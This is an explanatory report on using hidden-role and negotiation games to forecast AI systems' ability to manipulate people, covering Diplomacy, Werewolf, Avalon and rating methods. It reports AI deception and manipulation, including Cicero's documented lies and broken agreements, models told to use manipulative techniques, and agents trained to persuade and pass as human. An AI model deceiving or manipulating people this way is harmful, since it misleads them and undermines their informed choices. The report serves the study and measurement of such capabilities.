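# Forecasting AI social manipulation ability from hidden-role and negotiation games

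## The games, the ratings and the question

Forecasting social manipulation ability from games means using AI systems' performance in games of talk, bluff and betrayal to estimate how well they could persuade or manipulate people. Many are hidden-role games, in which some players secretly belong to a hostile side and the others must identify them. Others are negotiation games, in which players make deals they are free to break. Earlier poker programs played without talking. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also play games that require conversation, and each match produces a result and a transcript to study.

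Developers and regulators both have a use for such a forecast. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities in its models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Trials on people are slow, and ethics limits how much harm an experimenter may risk. Games are quicker and less risky to run. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, presents Werewolf as a way to probe a model's capacity for deception "without the stakes of real-world deployment". It is much less clear what a model's results in Werewolf imply about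 its ability to manipulate people outside the game.

### Five games

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom commands the armies and fleets of a European power in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. The surviving players may also agree on a draw, and about half of all games end that way. All units have the same strength and there are no dice, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. For example, if a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich alone, neither army moves. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, it is two against one and the German army must retreat. Before each round of moves the players negotiate, in private if they like, and then they write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. Everyone can see the board, so only the orders and the private conversations are hidden. Players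 can use the negotiations to arrange support, but their promises are not binding. The game with free negotiation is called full-press Diplomacy, and Meta's program Cicero played it against people in 2022. No-press Diplomacy is the same game without messages.

Werewolf, or Mafia, sets a small informed group against a large uninformed one. A moderator secretly gives each player a role. The werewolves know one another, while the villagers know only their own role, apart from special characters such as the seer, who learns one player's allegiance each night. At night the werewolves kill a villager. By day the survivors debate and vote one player out. The village wins when every werewolf is gone, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number. In a game of eight with two werewolves, two wrong votes are usually enough for the village to lose. Loyalties are hidden, and players can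 change the vote by talking, which matters because the village has almost no other way to remove werewolves. But each team wins or loses together, so a persuasive player with poor allies may still lose.

Like Werewolf, Avalon has two camps, but no one is killed. With five players, three are loyal and two are evil. A leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone votes openly on the proposal, and each member of an approved team hands in a card face down, for success or for failure. One failure card normally makes the mission fail. Evil wins after three failed missions, or after five rejected proposals in a row. The loyal side needs three successful missions, but evil can still win at the end by correctly naming Merlin, a loyal player who knows some or all of the evil players. Roles stay secret, and so does who played each failure card. Talk can change who goes on missions and whom the evil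 players take for Merlin. Players get harder evidence than in Werewolf, because when a two-person mission fails, at least one of its members is evil, whatever they say. Merlin also has a reason to mislead despite being loyal, because Merlin has to steer the others without appearing to know anything.

AI research on poker mostly uses Texas hold'em. The version in Kelly's Game Arena is heads-up no-limit, in which two players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player holds two private cards and shares five more that the dealer turns up in stages. A player can match a bet, raise it or fold during four rounds of betting. The pot goes to the player with the better five-card hand, or to the remaining player if the other folds, and results over many hands are measured in chips. Only the private cards are secret. The programs communicate only by betting, so talk cannot affect the result.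 A large bet on a worthless hand is still an attempt to create a false belief, but arithmetic is enough to justify it, since a bluff the size of the pot breaks even if the opponent folds half the time. A program can therefore learn to deceive in poker without being able to use language.

A bargaining game needs only two players and something to divide. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) gave language models a version in which the players split 100 tokens. Each player has a private value for the resource. After three rounds of discussion, which can influence what the other player decides to state, each commits to a stated value and receives tokens in proportion to it. If both players have a true value of 10 and state it honestly, they get 50 tokens each. If one claims 30 instead, that player gets 75. Players are scored on the tokens they receive, minus a penalty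 for misstatement in some versions, and there is no outright winner. The paper counts an overstatement of more than 10% as manipulation. Because the true value is on record, scoring this doesn't require interpreting the conversation.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. A doctor who explains the results of a drug trial is persuading, and so is a swindler. Manipulation is influence that works by distorting, withholding or arranging information so that the target makes a less informed decision. Zaman and colleagues use nearly the same wording and credit it to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026). That study's definition is somewhat broader and includes pressure that bypasses a person's reasoning,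 such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency.

Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. A werewolf may truthfully point out that a villager has switched votes twice. If the village then votes out that innocent player, the werewolf has deceived it with a true remark. A villager who makes the same kind of remark about a werewolf is persuading fairly. The two remarks could be identical word for word, so winning through talk doesn't by itself show manipulation. To tell them apart, an observer needs both the transcript and the secret roles, which games record.

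Another distinction is between capability, what a system can do when it tries, and propensity, what it tends to do when the choice is its own. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and offer test material for 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism. A car dealer may know how to keep a buyer from noticing a worn gearbox and still mention it to every customer. The two are harder to tell apart in a game. A model that draws the werewolf's role and confesses on the first day may be bad at lying or unwilling to lie, and the recorded result is a loss in either case. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists confusing propensity with capability among the common faults of existing evaluations.

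Akbulut and colleagues gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with people about public policy, and varied its instructions. When the instructions also told it to use manipulative techniques, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. Yet the two versions often did not differ measurably in how many people changed their beliefs or actions, so how often a model manipulates is a poor guide to how well it succeeds.

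Models' propensity to manipulate also seems to depend heavily on the setting. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of five tasks, under instructions that permitted it. The average correlation between the rankings for any two tasks was 0.055, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. With only six models, each individual correlation is unreliable, but four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative correlations.

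Hidden-role games measure capability more than propensity, because the rules require some players to lie and those who refuse lose. At best, the results can support a forecast of what a model could do for someone who asked it to manipulate people. How a chatbot behaves with a customer who hasn't asked for manipulation is a matter of propensity and needs separate tests.

### Ratings

Leagues of players usually report their results as ratings, and the commonest kind is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two players' ratings gives the expected result between them:

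expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the player's own rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win. For a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.32, and 1 divided by 1.32 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76%. Equally rated players should each score 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player about 91%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. A common setting limits the change in a rating to 32 points per game. With that limit, a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

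Ratings are relative to the pool of players. Adding 500 points to every member of a league would not change any of the predictions. So a model at the top of a league of models is good at beating those models, but its rating can't be used to predict how it would do in games with people unless people play in the same pool. This limit applies to the leagues in which models play each other at Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf.

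Team games are harder to rate than chess because the rating system must divide credit among teammates. A single Werewolf rating also combines skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception, so a perceptive villager who lies badly can get the same rating as a gifted liar who never spots a werewolf. The rating also reflects both the model and its harness, which is the software and prompts that show the model the state of the game and turn its output into moves and messages. A better harness can therefore raise the rating without any change to the model.

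### From the game to people outside it

A forecaster who starts from a game result and ends with a statement about manipulation in the world has to make four claims along the way:

- The game result reflects skill with words.
- That skill works on people as well as on models.
- It works when people have not agreed to play.
- The trend continues.

All four claims must be true for the argument to hold, so good evidence for one does not make up for a lack of evidence for another. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be about a 41% chance that all four were true. Nobody knows the real figures, and the claims are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how quickly moderate doubts add up.

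Skill with words is only one way to win these games. A Diplomacy player can win by moving armies well, and a villager in Werewolf by listening. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates social reading, which is inferring hidden roles and intentions from behaviour, from social influence, which is shaping what other players believe and decide. Both affect the win rate. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports that models nearer the persuasive end of its scale won less often at Werewolf. These models identified other players' roles correctly 35% to 42% of the time, against 44% to 53% for models nearer the compliant end. The scale measures a tendency to persuade rather than skill at it, so the finding does not prove that skilled persuaders lose, but it is a reason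 to doubt that win rate measures persuasion. Experiments that remove the messages, together with transcripts that show who lied and who believed it, can help show whether persuasion led to the wins.

The skill may work better or worse on people than on bots. In an experiment by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a persuader had to win a target over to one of three proposals by disclosing some facts and withholding others. In the harder condition, the persuader did not know what the target knew or wanted, and had to ask. Against a scripted bot that weighed only the facts, OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 6% of the time and human persuaders 29%. When people with the same kind of assigned preferences replaced the bot, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. With little more than 40 games on each side, o3's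 lead over human persuaders in the second comparison is uncertain, though its rise from 6% to 51% is much firmer. Moore and colleagues attribute o3's success partly to the human targets being more cooperative than the bot and more open to rhetoric. A forecaster who had only the bot games would have concluded that o3 was a poor persuader, so evidence about whether the skill works on people has to come from games with human players.

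Werewolf players also know that somebody will lie, have agreed to it, and are looking for the liar. The target of a scam or political campaign may suspect nothing, which should make manipulation easier outside the game. But that target can also walk away, take time to decide or call a friend, whereas a villager in Werewolf must vote before nightfall. It is hard to say in advance which effect is larger. Akbulut and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks often cover only game-like settings and miss the open-ended, high-stakes ones where harm occurs. Trials in which models try to change people's beliefs or actions outside any game bear most directly on this claim, although those people have agreed to take part in a study.

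Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts the outcome it stands for outside the test. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes that outcome to be performance in real-world deployment. A researcher could rate a couple of dozen models at Werewolf, have each of them talk to people about an investment or a new law, and see whether the models with higher ratings change more minds. If the correlation were strong, a forecaster would not need to explain why the game works as a test.

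Such a correlation between game results and persuasion could reflect general capability, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most. A mathematics test might then predict persuasion as well as Werewolf does, and the game would add no information. The correlation could also weaken once developers began to train models on the game itself.

Such checks are not routine. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. It found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

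A correlation that holds among present models may not hold among later ones, which are the subject of a forecast. Measuring the trend requires results from successive models in the same game, with the same harness and opponents of fixed strength. Elo ratings make this harder because the pool changes whenever a new model joins. Against an opponent whose rating stays at the model's starting level, a climb from 1,000 to 1,200 improves the odds of winning as much as a climb from 1,500 to 1,700, but the Elo formula doesn't imply that the two climbs bring the same gain in the ability to manipulate a person.

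## Matches against people in Diplomacy, Avalon and Werewolf

### DeepRole, a silent Avalon player

DeepRole, a program that could neither send nor read messages, did better than people at Avalon. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, put it on ProAvalon.com, a website for Avalon players, and collected 2,189 five-player games that mixed people with copies of the program. The people knew which players were programs and could chat as usual.

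DeepRole learned the game only by playing against itself. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible deals of the roles, and rules out any that contradict what has happened, such as a deal in which everyone on a failed mission is loyal. It then simulates the next part of the game many times, and after each pass it raises the probability of choosing moves that would have turned out better. This method, counterfactual regret minimisation, comes from poker programs. Neural networks estimate the value of later positions, so the simulations don't have to run to the end of the game.

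DeepRole won 60.0% of the 80 Avalon games it played as the fifth player with four people, while people in the same position won 48.1% of 1,675 games. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. As a spy, the role that requires concealment, DeepRole won 67.4% of the time and people won 59.7%, though DeepRole played only 43 games as a spy. It hid its loyalty using only votes and mission cards, so a program can have a high win rate in Avalon without conversational skill.

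### How Cicero plays Diplomacy

Training a program only against itself works well in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as heads-up poker. With enough computing power, the program approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Diplomacy offers no such guarantee, because players need allies, and a strategy that works with copies of the program may not work with people. For example, if the copies have all learned to treat a fleet in the English Channel as a routine precaution, a person playing England may still take it for an attack and look for another partner.

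Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, found that even in games without messages, a self-play program that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy did poorly with several human players, because its play did not fit the expectations of potential allies. Language makes the problem worse. In earlier experiments, programs that learned to negotiate with each other did well at the task but used language that people could not interpret. DeepRole avoided the problem, perhaps because votes and mission cards leave little room for private conventions.

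Meta's researchers therefore built Cicero, their program for full-press Diplomacy, around records of human play. These covered 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages in all. They trained Cicero's dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, first on internet text and then on these messages. The model writes each message based on the conversation so far, the state of the board and a set of planned moves for both the sender and the recipient.

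These planned moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues call intents, connect Cicero's messages to its strategy. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" To train this model, the team needed an intent for every message in the human games. They couldn't use the moves players went on to make, because players lie and change their minds. Instead, they trained a second model on turns in which a lie detector classified the player as truthful. For each message, the second model predicted what the two players would do if the conversation ended there.

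The intents improved Cicero's messages. Experts rated messages for 126 game situations and found 93% of Cicero's consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a version that was given neither the intents nor the board. They judged 37% of Cicero's messages notably better than an average player's, and 21% of the simpler version's.

A separate planner supplies the intents during play. It predicts what each player will do by assuming that people want a good result but also tend to play as people usually do:

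adjusted value = expected value − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and λ sets its weight. Human play is predicted by a model that imitates people and takes the conversation into account, so a promise or threat can change the forecast. At each step of the calculation, the probability of a move is proportional to its human probability multiplied by e^(value/λ). Suppose people attack 20% of the time and hold 80% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more than holding. The planner then gives the attack a probability of about 22% with λ at 1, 40% with λ at 0.1, and almost 100% with λ at 0.01. Cicero learned the value of positions by playing against itself under the same penalty, which kept its play close to human play.

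After predicting the other players' moves, Cicero chooses its best moves in response, and updates this plan whenever it sends or receives a message. Each draft message must pass several filters. A group of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. A third estimates how a message would change the other players' behaviour and blocks it if Cicero would be worse off, for example because it warns a neighbour of a coming attack.

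### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022, and sent 5,277 messages. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes, so a game took no more than two hours. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so equally good players would average 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league against 20 other entrants.

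The website had told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but players learned that Cicero was in their games only after the study was over. No player voiced suspicion of a machine in messages during play, although one raised the possibility in a chat afterwards. Cicero made mistakes, such as contradicting its own plans. Bakhtin and colleagues think these attracted little attention because players were short of time and people make similar mistakes.

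The league shows that a program can negotiate with people well enough to win in a game where players choose their allies. It is weaker evidence of skill at long-term manipulation, because Cicero considered only how messages would affect the current turn's moves and did not model how they might build or damage a relationship over a whole game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's communication, objects that the league measured only whether Cicero won.

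### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta presented Cicero as an honest player in a game where lying is common. Bakhtin and colleagues call its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI has published a video about its use of honesty as a tactic. Parts of the design fit that description. The model that labelled the training messages was trained on truthful turns, and during play Cicero based each message on the move it planned to make that turn.

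Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and concluded that Cicero was an expert liar. In one game Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that it was ready. In another exchange, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Cicero once went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

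A player may mean a promise when making it and change their mind later, so a broken promise is not always a lie. Cicero was likely to change its mind because it replanned constantly, and what it had said in conversation did little to bind it. When it chose its own move, λ, the weight on staying close to predicted human play, was only 0.003. Suppose that after a given conversation people would keep their word 99% of the time and attack 1% of the time. If an outright win is worth 1, Cicero would attack for an expected gain of about 0.014.

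Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its agreement with Germany before its promise to England. The order of the messages supports them. Cicero's design suggests how this could have happened without a plan to lie. Only the current turn's intent came from its real plan, while a model that imitates people produced the intents for later turns. A promise about what France would do if someone invaded may therefore have had no connection with the planner. The filter for contradictions also caught only 65% of them in a test. Intents cover only moves on the board, so small talk such as the girlfriend remark came from a model that had learned to write like the people in its training data.

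These explanations concern how the false messages arose, but England still ended up with a false belief that helped Cicero. That counts as deception under Park and colleagues' definition, which does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own. The filter that blocked messages harmful to Cicero's position also withheld hostile plans from the players they threatened. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accepts that the developers aimed for honesty but still classifies Cicero as deceptive. It attributes the deception to pursuing a goal in a game where disclosing an attack puts a player at a disadvantage.

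Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, as saying that it would "never intentionally backstab", which is hard to reconcile with the North Sea case. A handful of examples can't refute the claim that Cicero was "largely honest", because that claim is about how often it was honest. Park and colleagues do not give a rate of deception or compare Cicero with the people it played. Their examples are still evidence about Cicero's propensity to deceive, because Diplomacy allows lying without requiring it, whereas a werewolf in Werewolf has to lie. This evidence suggests that a program built to be honest may still deceive people when it is also built to win.

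### Werewolf from 2023 to early 2025

Early Werewolf agents had trouble in the roles that depend most on talk. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) tested an agent, Deep Wolf, in games with four people. As a villager, it won 56% of the time, about the same as the human average of 55%. As a werewolf, it won 29% of the time, compared with 52% for humans. As the seer, who has to convince the village of what they learned at night, it won 25% of the time, compared with 60% for humans. Many of the human players had win rates of 0% or 100% in a role, which suggests they played very few games in it, so only the large gaps are worth considering.

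*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) describes an agent that won about as often as people did. It uses a language model to work out the likely roles and propose several things to say or do, and then a small network, trained by trial and error, picks one. The network corrects habits that opponents could exploit, such as the language model's tendency to kill the player with the number 0 on the first night. In the experiment, 160 people each played ten seven-player games, knowing which players were AI. At a table with six people, the agent won 52% of the time, the same as a person in that seat, while the language model alone won 42%. As a werewolf, the agent won 67% of the time and people won 66%. Each figure is an average over 100 games, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of several points in either direction.

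The machine won as often as a person even when the other players knew which player it was. People could identify other agents of the period by how they talked. In *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), all eight student players found the language models easy to recognise because the models kept asking others for information instead of analysing the game. The models also made things up, such as accusing a player of keeping silent before that player's turn had come.

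Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, reduced this difference in style by training on human play. They collected 331 games from 17 experienced players, who also wrote down the reasons for their decisions, and trained a 72-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The model then played against a varied set of other models. The researchers used fixed rules, other players' votes and a checking model to label each decision as desirable or unacceptable, then trained the model to make desirable decisions more often. Labelling each decision separately avoids treating every move by the winning team as a good one.

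The human opponents were 14 veterans who had each played more than 1,000 games. In one series of 20 games, the model played every role on one side and people played every role on the other. The model won seven of its ten games as the werewolves and five of its ten as the villagers. If the two sides were equally good, the model would still win at least 12 of the 20 games about a quarter of the time, so the series is evidence of parity at most. In 30 further games with mixed teams, the model won 61.8% (±8.3 points) and the people averaged 54%.

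Ye and colleagues did not tell the players beforehand that AI was taking part, but asked them to judge whether each of the other players was human. The players were right about the new model 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. In the games between people and machines, passing as human also mattered for the result, because a player who could spot a machine would know it was an enemy.

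### Avalon with conversation

By 2025, Avalon agents could talk with other players. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAIL, an agent that pairs a language model with a probability calculation. The language model writes GRAIL's messages and rates whether the chat makes a player seem more or less suspicious. The calculation combines these ratings with the record of votes and missions, using a small neural network trained on more than 100,000 human games without their chat. GRAIL approves a team only if it estimates that every member is more likely to be good than evil.

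In the human test, two people played the evil side against three copies of GRAIL and one other person. The same participants also played against three copies of OpenAI's o4-mini. GRAIL's team won 67% of its 15 games and o4-mini's team won 27% of its 15, a difference just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.054). The 44 participants were student volunteers. The test included no games between all-human teams, so there is no human baseline for GRAIL's win rate.

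The researchers tried to hide the AI agents from participants. They ran two games in the same room at once, so that each participant would see six people, the number a game needs. They also delayed the agents' messages to imitate typing and instructed the language model to write like a college student. Some participants still noticed the agents. In questionnaires after the games, they rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of the human players on the good side.

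GRAIL plays only the good side, in a version of Avalon without Merlin, so it tests the ability to detect lies rather than tell them. Rahimirad and colleagues say that it often fails to present its reasoning persuasively. In games between agents, a version of GRAIL that ignored what others said still won 75% of the time, even with a small language model. When people played the evil side instead of agents, GRAIL was less certain of the roles and the chat helped it more.

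### One person among several agents

In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly for persuasion in Werewolf. Before an agent speaks, a language model lists three desirable replies from the next player and three undesirable ones. A second model then rewrites the agent's statement. During training, this second model was rewarded when its wording made the desirable replies more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. The likelihoods came from another language model that stood in for the next player, so the training used no human reactions.

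Sixteen volunteers then played five games each, with one person and six agents at the table. Ten had played Werewolf before, four knew only the rules and two were new to it. With rewriting, the best agent won 44.1% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the volunteers and 41.3% for the same agent without rewriting. The volunteers voted against this agent 0.39 times per game with rewriting and 0.54 times without it. With rewriting, a simpler agent's win rate rose from 20.7% to 28.8%, and the volunteers' votes against it fell from 1.58 to 1.08 per game.

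Because only the wording changed, this is more direct evidence of the effect of talk than a comparison between two different agents. But 80 games are too few to establish win-rate gains of this size. Six of the seven players were also models, so an agent could win mostly by persuading other models. People's votes are a better guide to the agent's effect on them, but they measure how well it avoided suspicion rather than whether it could persuade someone to vote for a particular target.

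Researchers continued to test Werewolf agents with people in 2026. *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds video to the game. Its agent reads a player's words, gestures and facial expressions from a camera and answers through an animated face with a synthetic voice. In a user study, the agent improved the quality of interaction between people and AI. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* also includes games in which one person plays through a web page and language models control the other players. The models in one of its sample games include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and CaM-Wolf uses a version of Qwen2.5 to interpret the video. These models were old by 2026, so the matches may understate what the newest models could do against people.

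### Players, stakes and disclosure

The people in these matches were mostly hobbyists and students who volunteered for a game. The stakes were low. Participants in the GRAIL study received a $10 gift card, and a player who fell for a lie in the Cicero league lost some points. Most of the games were in text and finished in one sitting, so an agent could not gain a person's trust over weeks, as a scammer might. The players also expected lies. The consent form for the 2023 Werewolf experiment with 160 people warned participants that the AI agents might be dishonest.

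DeepRole's opponents and the 160 Werewolf players knew which players were AI, while the people who faced Cicero, GRAIL and the model of Ye and colleagues did not. The agents were competitive with people under both conditions, but they differed in so many other ways that the matches can't show how much disclosure matters. An experiment could measure its effect by telling a random half of the players about the AI and keeping everything else the same.

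Cicero's league remains the best evidence that a program can compete with people at negotiation, since six of the seven players in each game were human and every alliance Cicero made needed a person's agreement. But the league compared Cicero only with its opponents, not with a version that could not send messages, so the 25.8% average does not show how much its messages contributed.

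## Experiments that take the talking away

An experimenter can measure how much a player's messages contribute to its score by removing them, keeping its strategy the same, and seeing how far the score falls. If a Diplomacy program ends with six supply centres when it can talk and five when it can't, its messages added one centre in those games. An experimenter can also send random messages in the player's name, so that it still appears to converse, or reword its messages without changing their content.

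### Cicero against copies of itself

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The three could use Cicero's full language in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions, such as offers of support, got through. In the remaining 60, they sent random messages from old Diplomacy games, matched for sender, recipient and year. A regression estimated how the final number of supply centres depended on the type of message and the power played.

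Neither full language nor messages limited to game actions changed the number of centres significantly compared with random messages. The action-only messages did best, adding 0.2 centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6).

Cicero's messages may still have helped. Seven players share 34 centres, an average of just under five each, so the interval includes a gain of almost a fifth over that average. The recipients were also copies of Cicero, which may respond less to messages than people do.

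### Cicero against people who knew about it

The same researchers ran 24 games in which people took two to four of the seven seats and copies of Cicero took the rest. The human players came from Diplomacy forums and knew that a machine was taking part. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. The difference is probably not luck, but it is a smaller advantage than 20 wins in 24 games suggests.

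Players also guessed which powers were machines. The researchers scored the guesses from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missed machines and people mistaken for machines. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. Cicero had passed unnoticed in the 2022 league, where players didn't know a machine was playing.

The researchers measured what the messages achieved by comparing them with the players' orders. People entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and Cicero's intents served as its plans. A player breaks a commitment by agreeing to a move and then leaving it out of the final orders. A player persuades another by suggesting a move that the other had not planned but includes in their final orders.

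In the paper's example, England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany attacks Norway instead, it has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany had already planned to move to Sweden, the move does not count as persuasion.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
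|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. The experiment can't show whether Cicero was less skilled or people discounted suggestions from a player they took for a machine.

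The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. They were counted by a program that translates messages into moves, and in a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, compared with 81% for persuasion. The program also checks only moves, so it misses false promises of alliance. Even so, the table provides the human baseline that Park and colleagues' examples lacked, and Cicero's measured rate was lower than the human rate.

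Players nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They also marked their own lies, which made up 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of those to other people. Recipients caught five of the 45 lies that people told each other.

Cicero thus won most of its games even though it persuaded people less often than human players did, which fits the researchers' view that it relied on tactics. But every Cicero in these games could send messages, so the games don't show how much worse it would have done without talking.

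Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, came closer to such a test by turning Cicero into an adviser. In 12 games with 41 players, they randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither on each turn. Players gained slightly more centres with suggested moves, did worse with suggested messages alone, and did best with both. However, novices accepted only 6.3% of the suggested messages and experienced players 3.4%, so the results are weak evidence of how Cicero's messages affect their recipients.

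All these results concern one system from 2022, whose language model is very small by 2026 standards. Later researchers have mostly used Cicero and Diplomacy for other purposes. For example, *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses part of Cicero to detect proposals likely to be deceptive, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines how negotiation tactics relate to success in the game.

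### Newer models in Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's o3 with Moonshot's Kimi-K2. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score combined how long the model survived, how many centres it held and how early it won. In no-press games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). In full-press games, it led by 0.65 points (p = 0.79), a difference that could easily be chance.

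Other players had a better opinion of o3 than of Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, skill at building good relations could lower a player's score. But the experiment doesn't establish that negotiation narrowed the gap. The p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 points for the drop from 3.1 to 0.65, which is larger than the drop itself.

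*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports larger changes in the same direction for some models. When negotiation was allowed, OpenAI's o1 fell from 17 supply centres to 10, the largest loss of any model, and o1-preview fell from 15 to 11, while GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17. Yet the other players accepted 67% of o1's proposals, the highest rate among the six models, and 37% of GPT-4o's, the lowest. The benchmark gives no margins of error for the centre counts, so chance may explain much of these changes.

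Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion separately from winning. They set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations in a single phase of negotiation. They prescribed the method, such as reasoned argument, a sincere apology or a lie, and ran 20 trials of each. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other powers. An attempt succeeded if a power raised its rating of Turkey above "enemy".

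Lies and apologies worked much more often than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness, although lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing. Because every model started from the same position, better tactics can't explain these differences. But the only target was one small model, and people might respond quite differently. The experiment also measured the rating the target wrote down rather than the orders it gave.

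### Werewolf and Mafia without discussion

Talk matters much more in Werewolf. In *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten language models played 270 games with discussion and 270 without. Both sets used the same models, seats and roles. One model controlled all the werewolves in a game and another controlled all the villagers. Removing discussion raised the werewolves' win rate from 56% to 73%. When GPT-5-mini controlled the villagers, they won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without.

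Most of the loss came from the seer being unable to tell the village what they had learned at night. The seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as voting at random. Silence also removed the reasoning that models write out as they speak, so the researchers ran a third set of games in which each player reasoned privately instead of speaking. The werewolves won 69% of these games and GPT-5-mini's villages won 22%, so the benefit of discussion came from what other players said.

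Discussion also widened the gap between strong and weak models but hardly changed their order. The highest and lowest Werewolf ratings were 725 Elo points apart with discussion and 232 without it. By the Elo formula, the top model should score about 98% against the bottom one with discussion and 79% without it.

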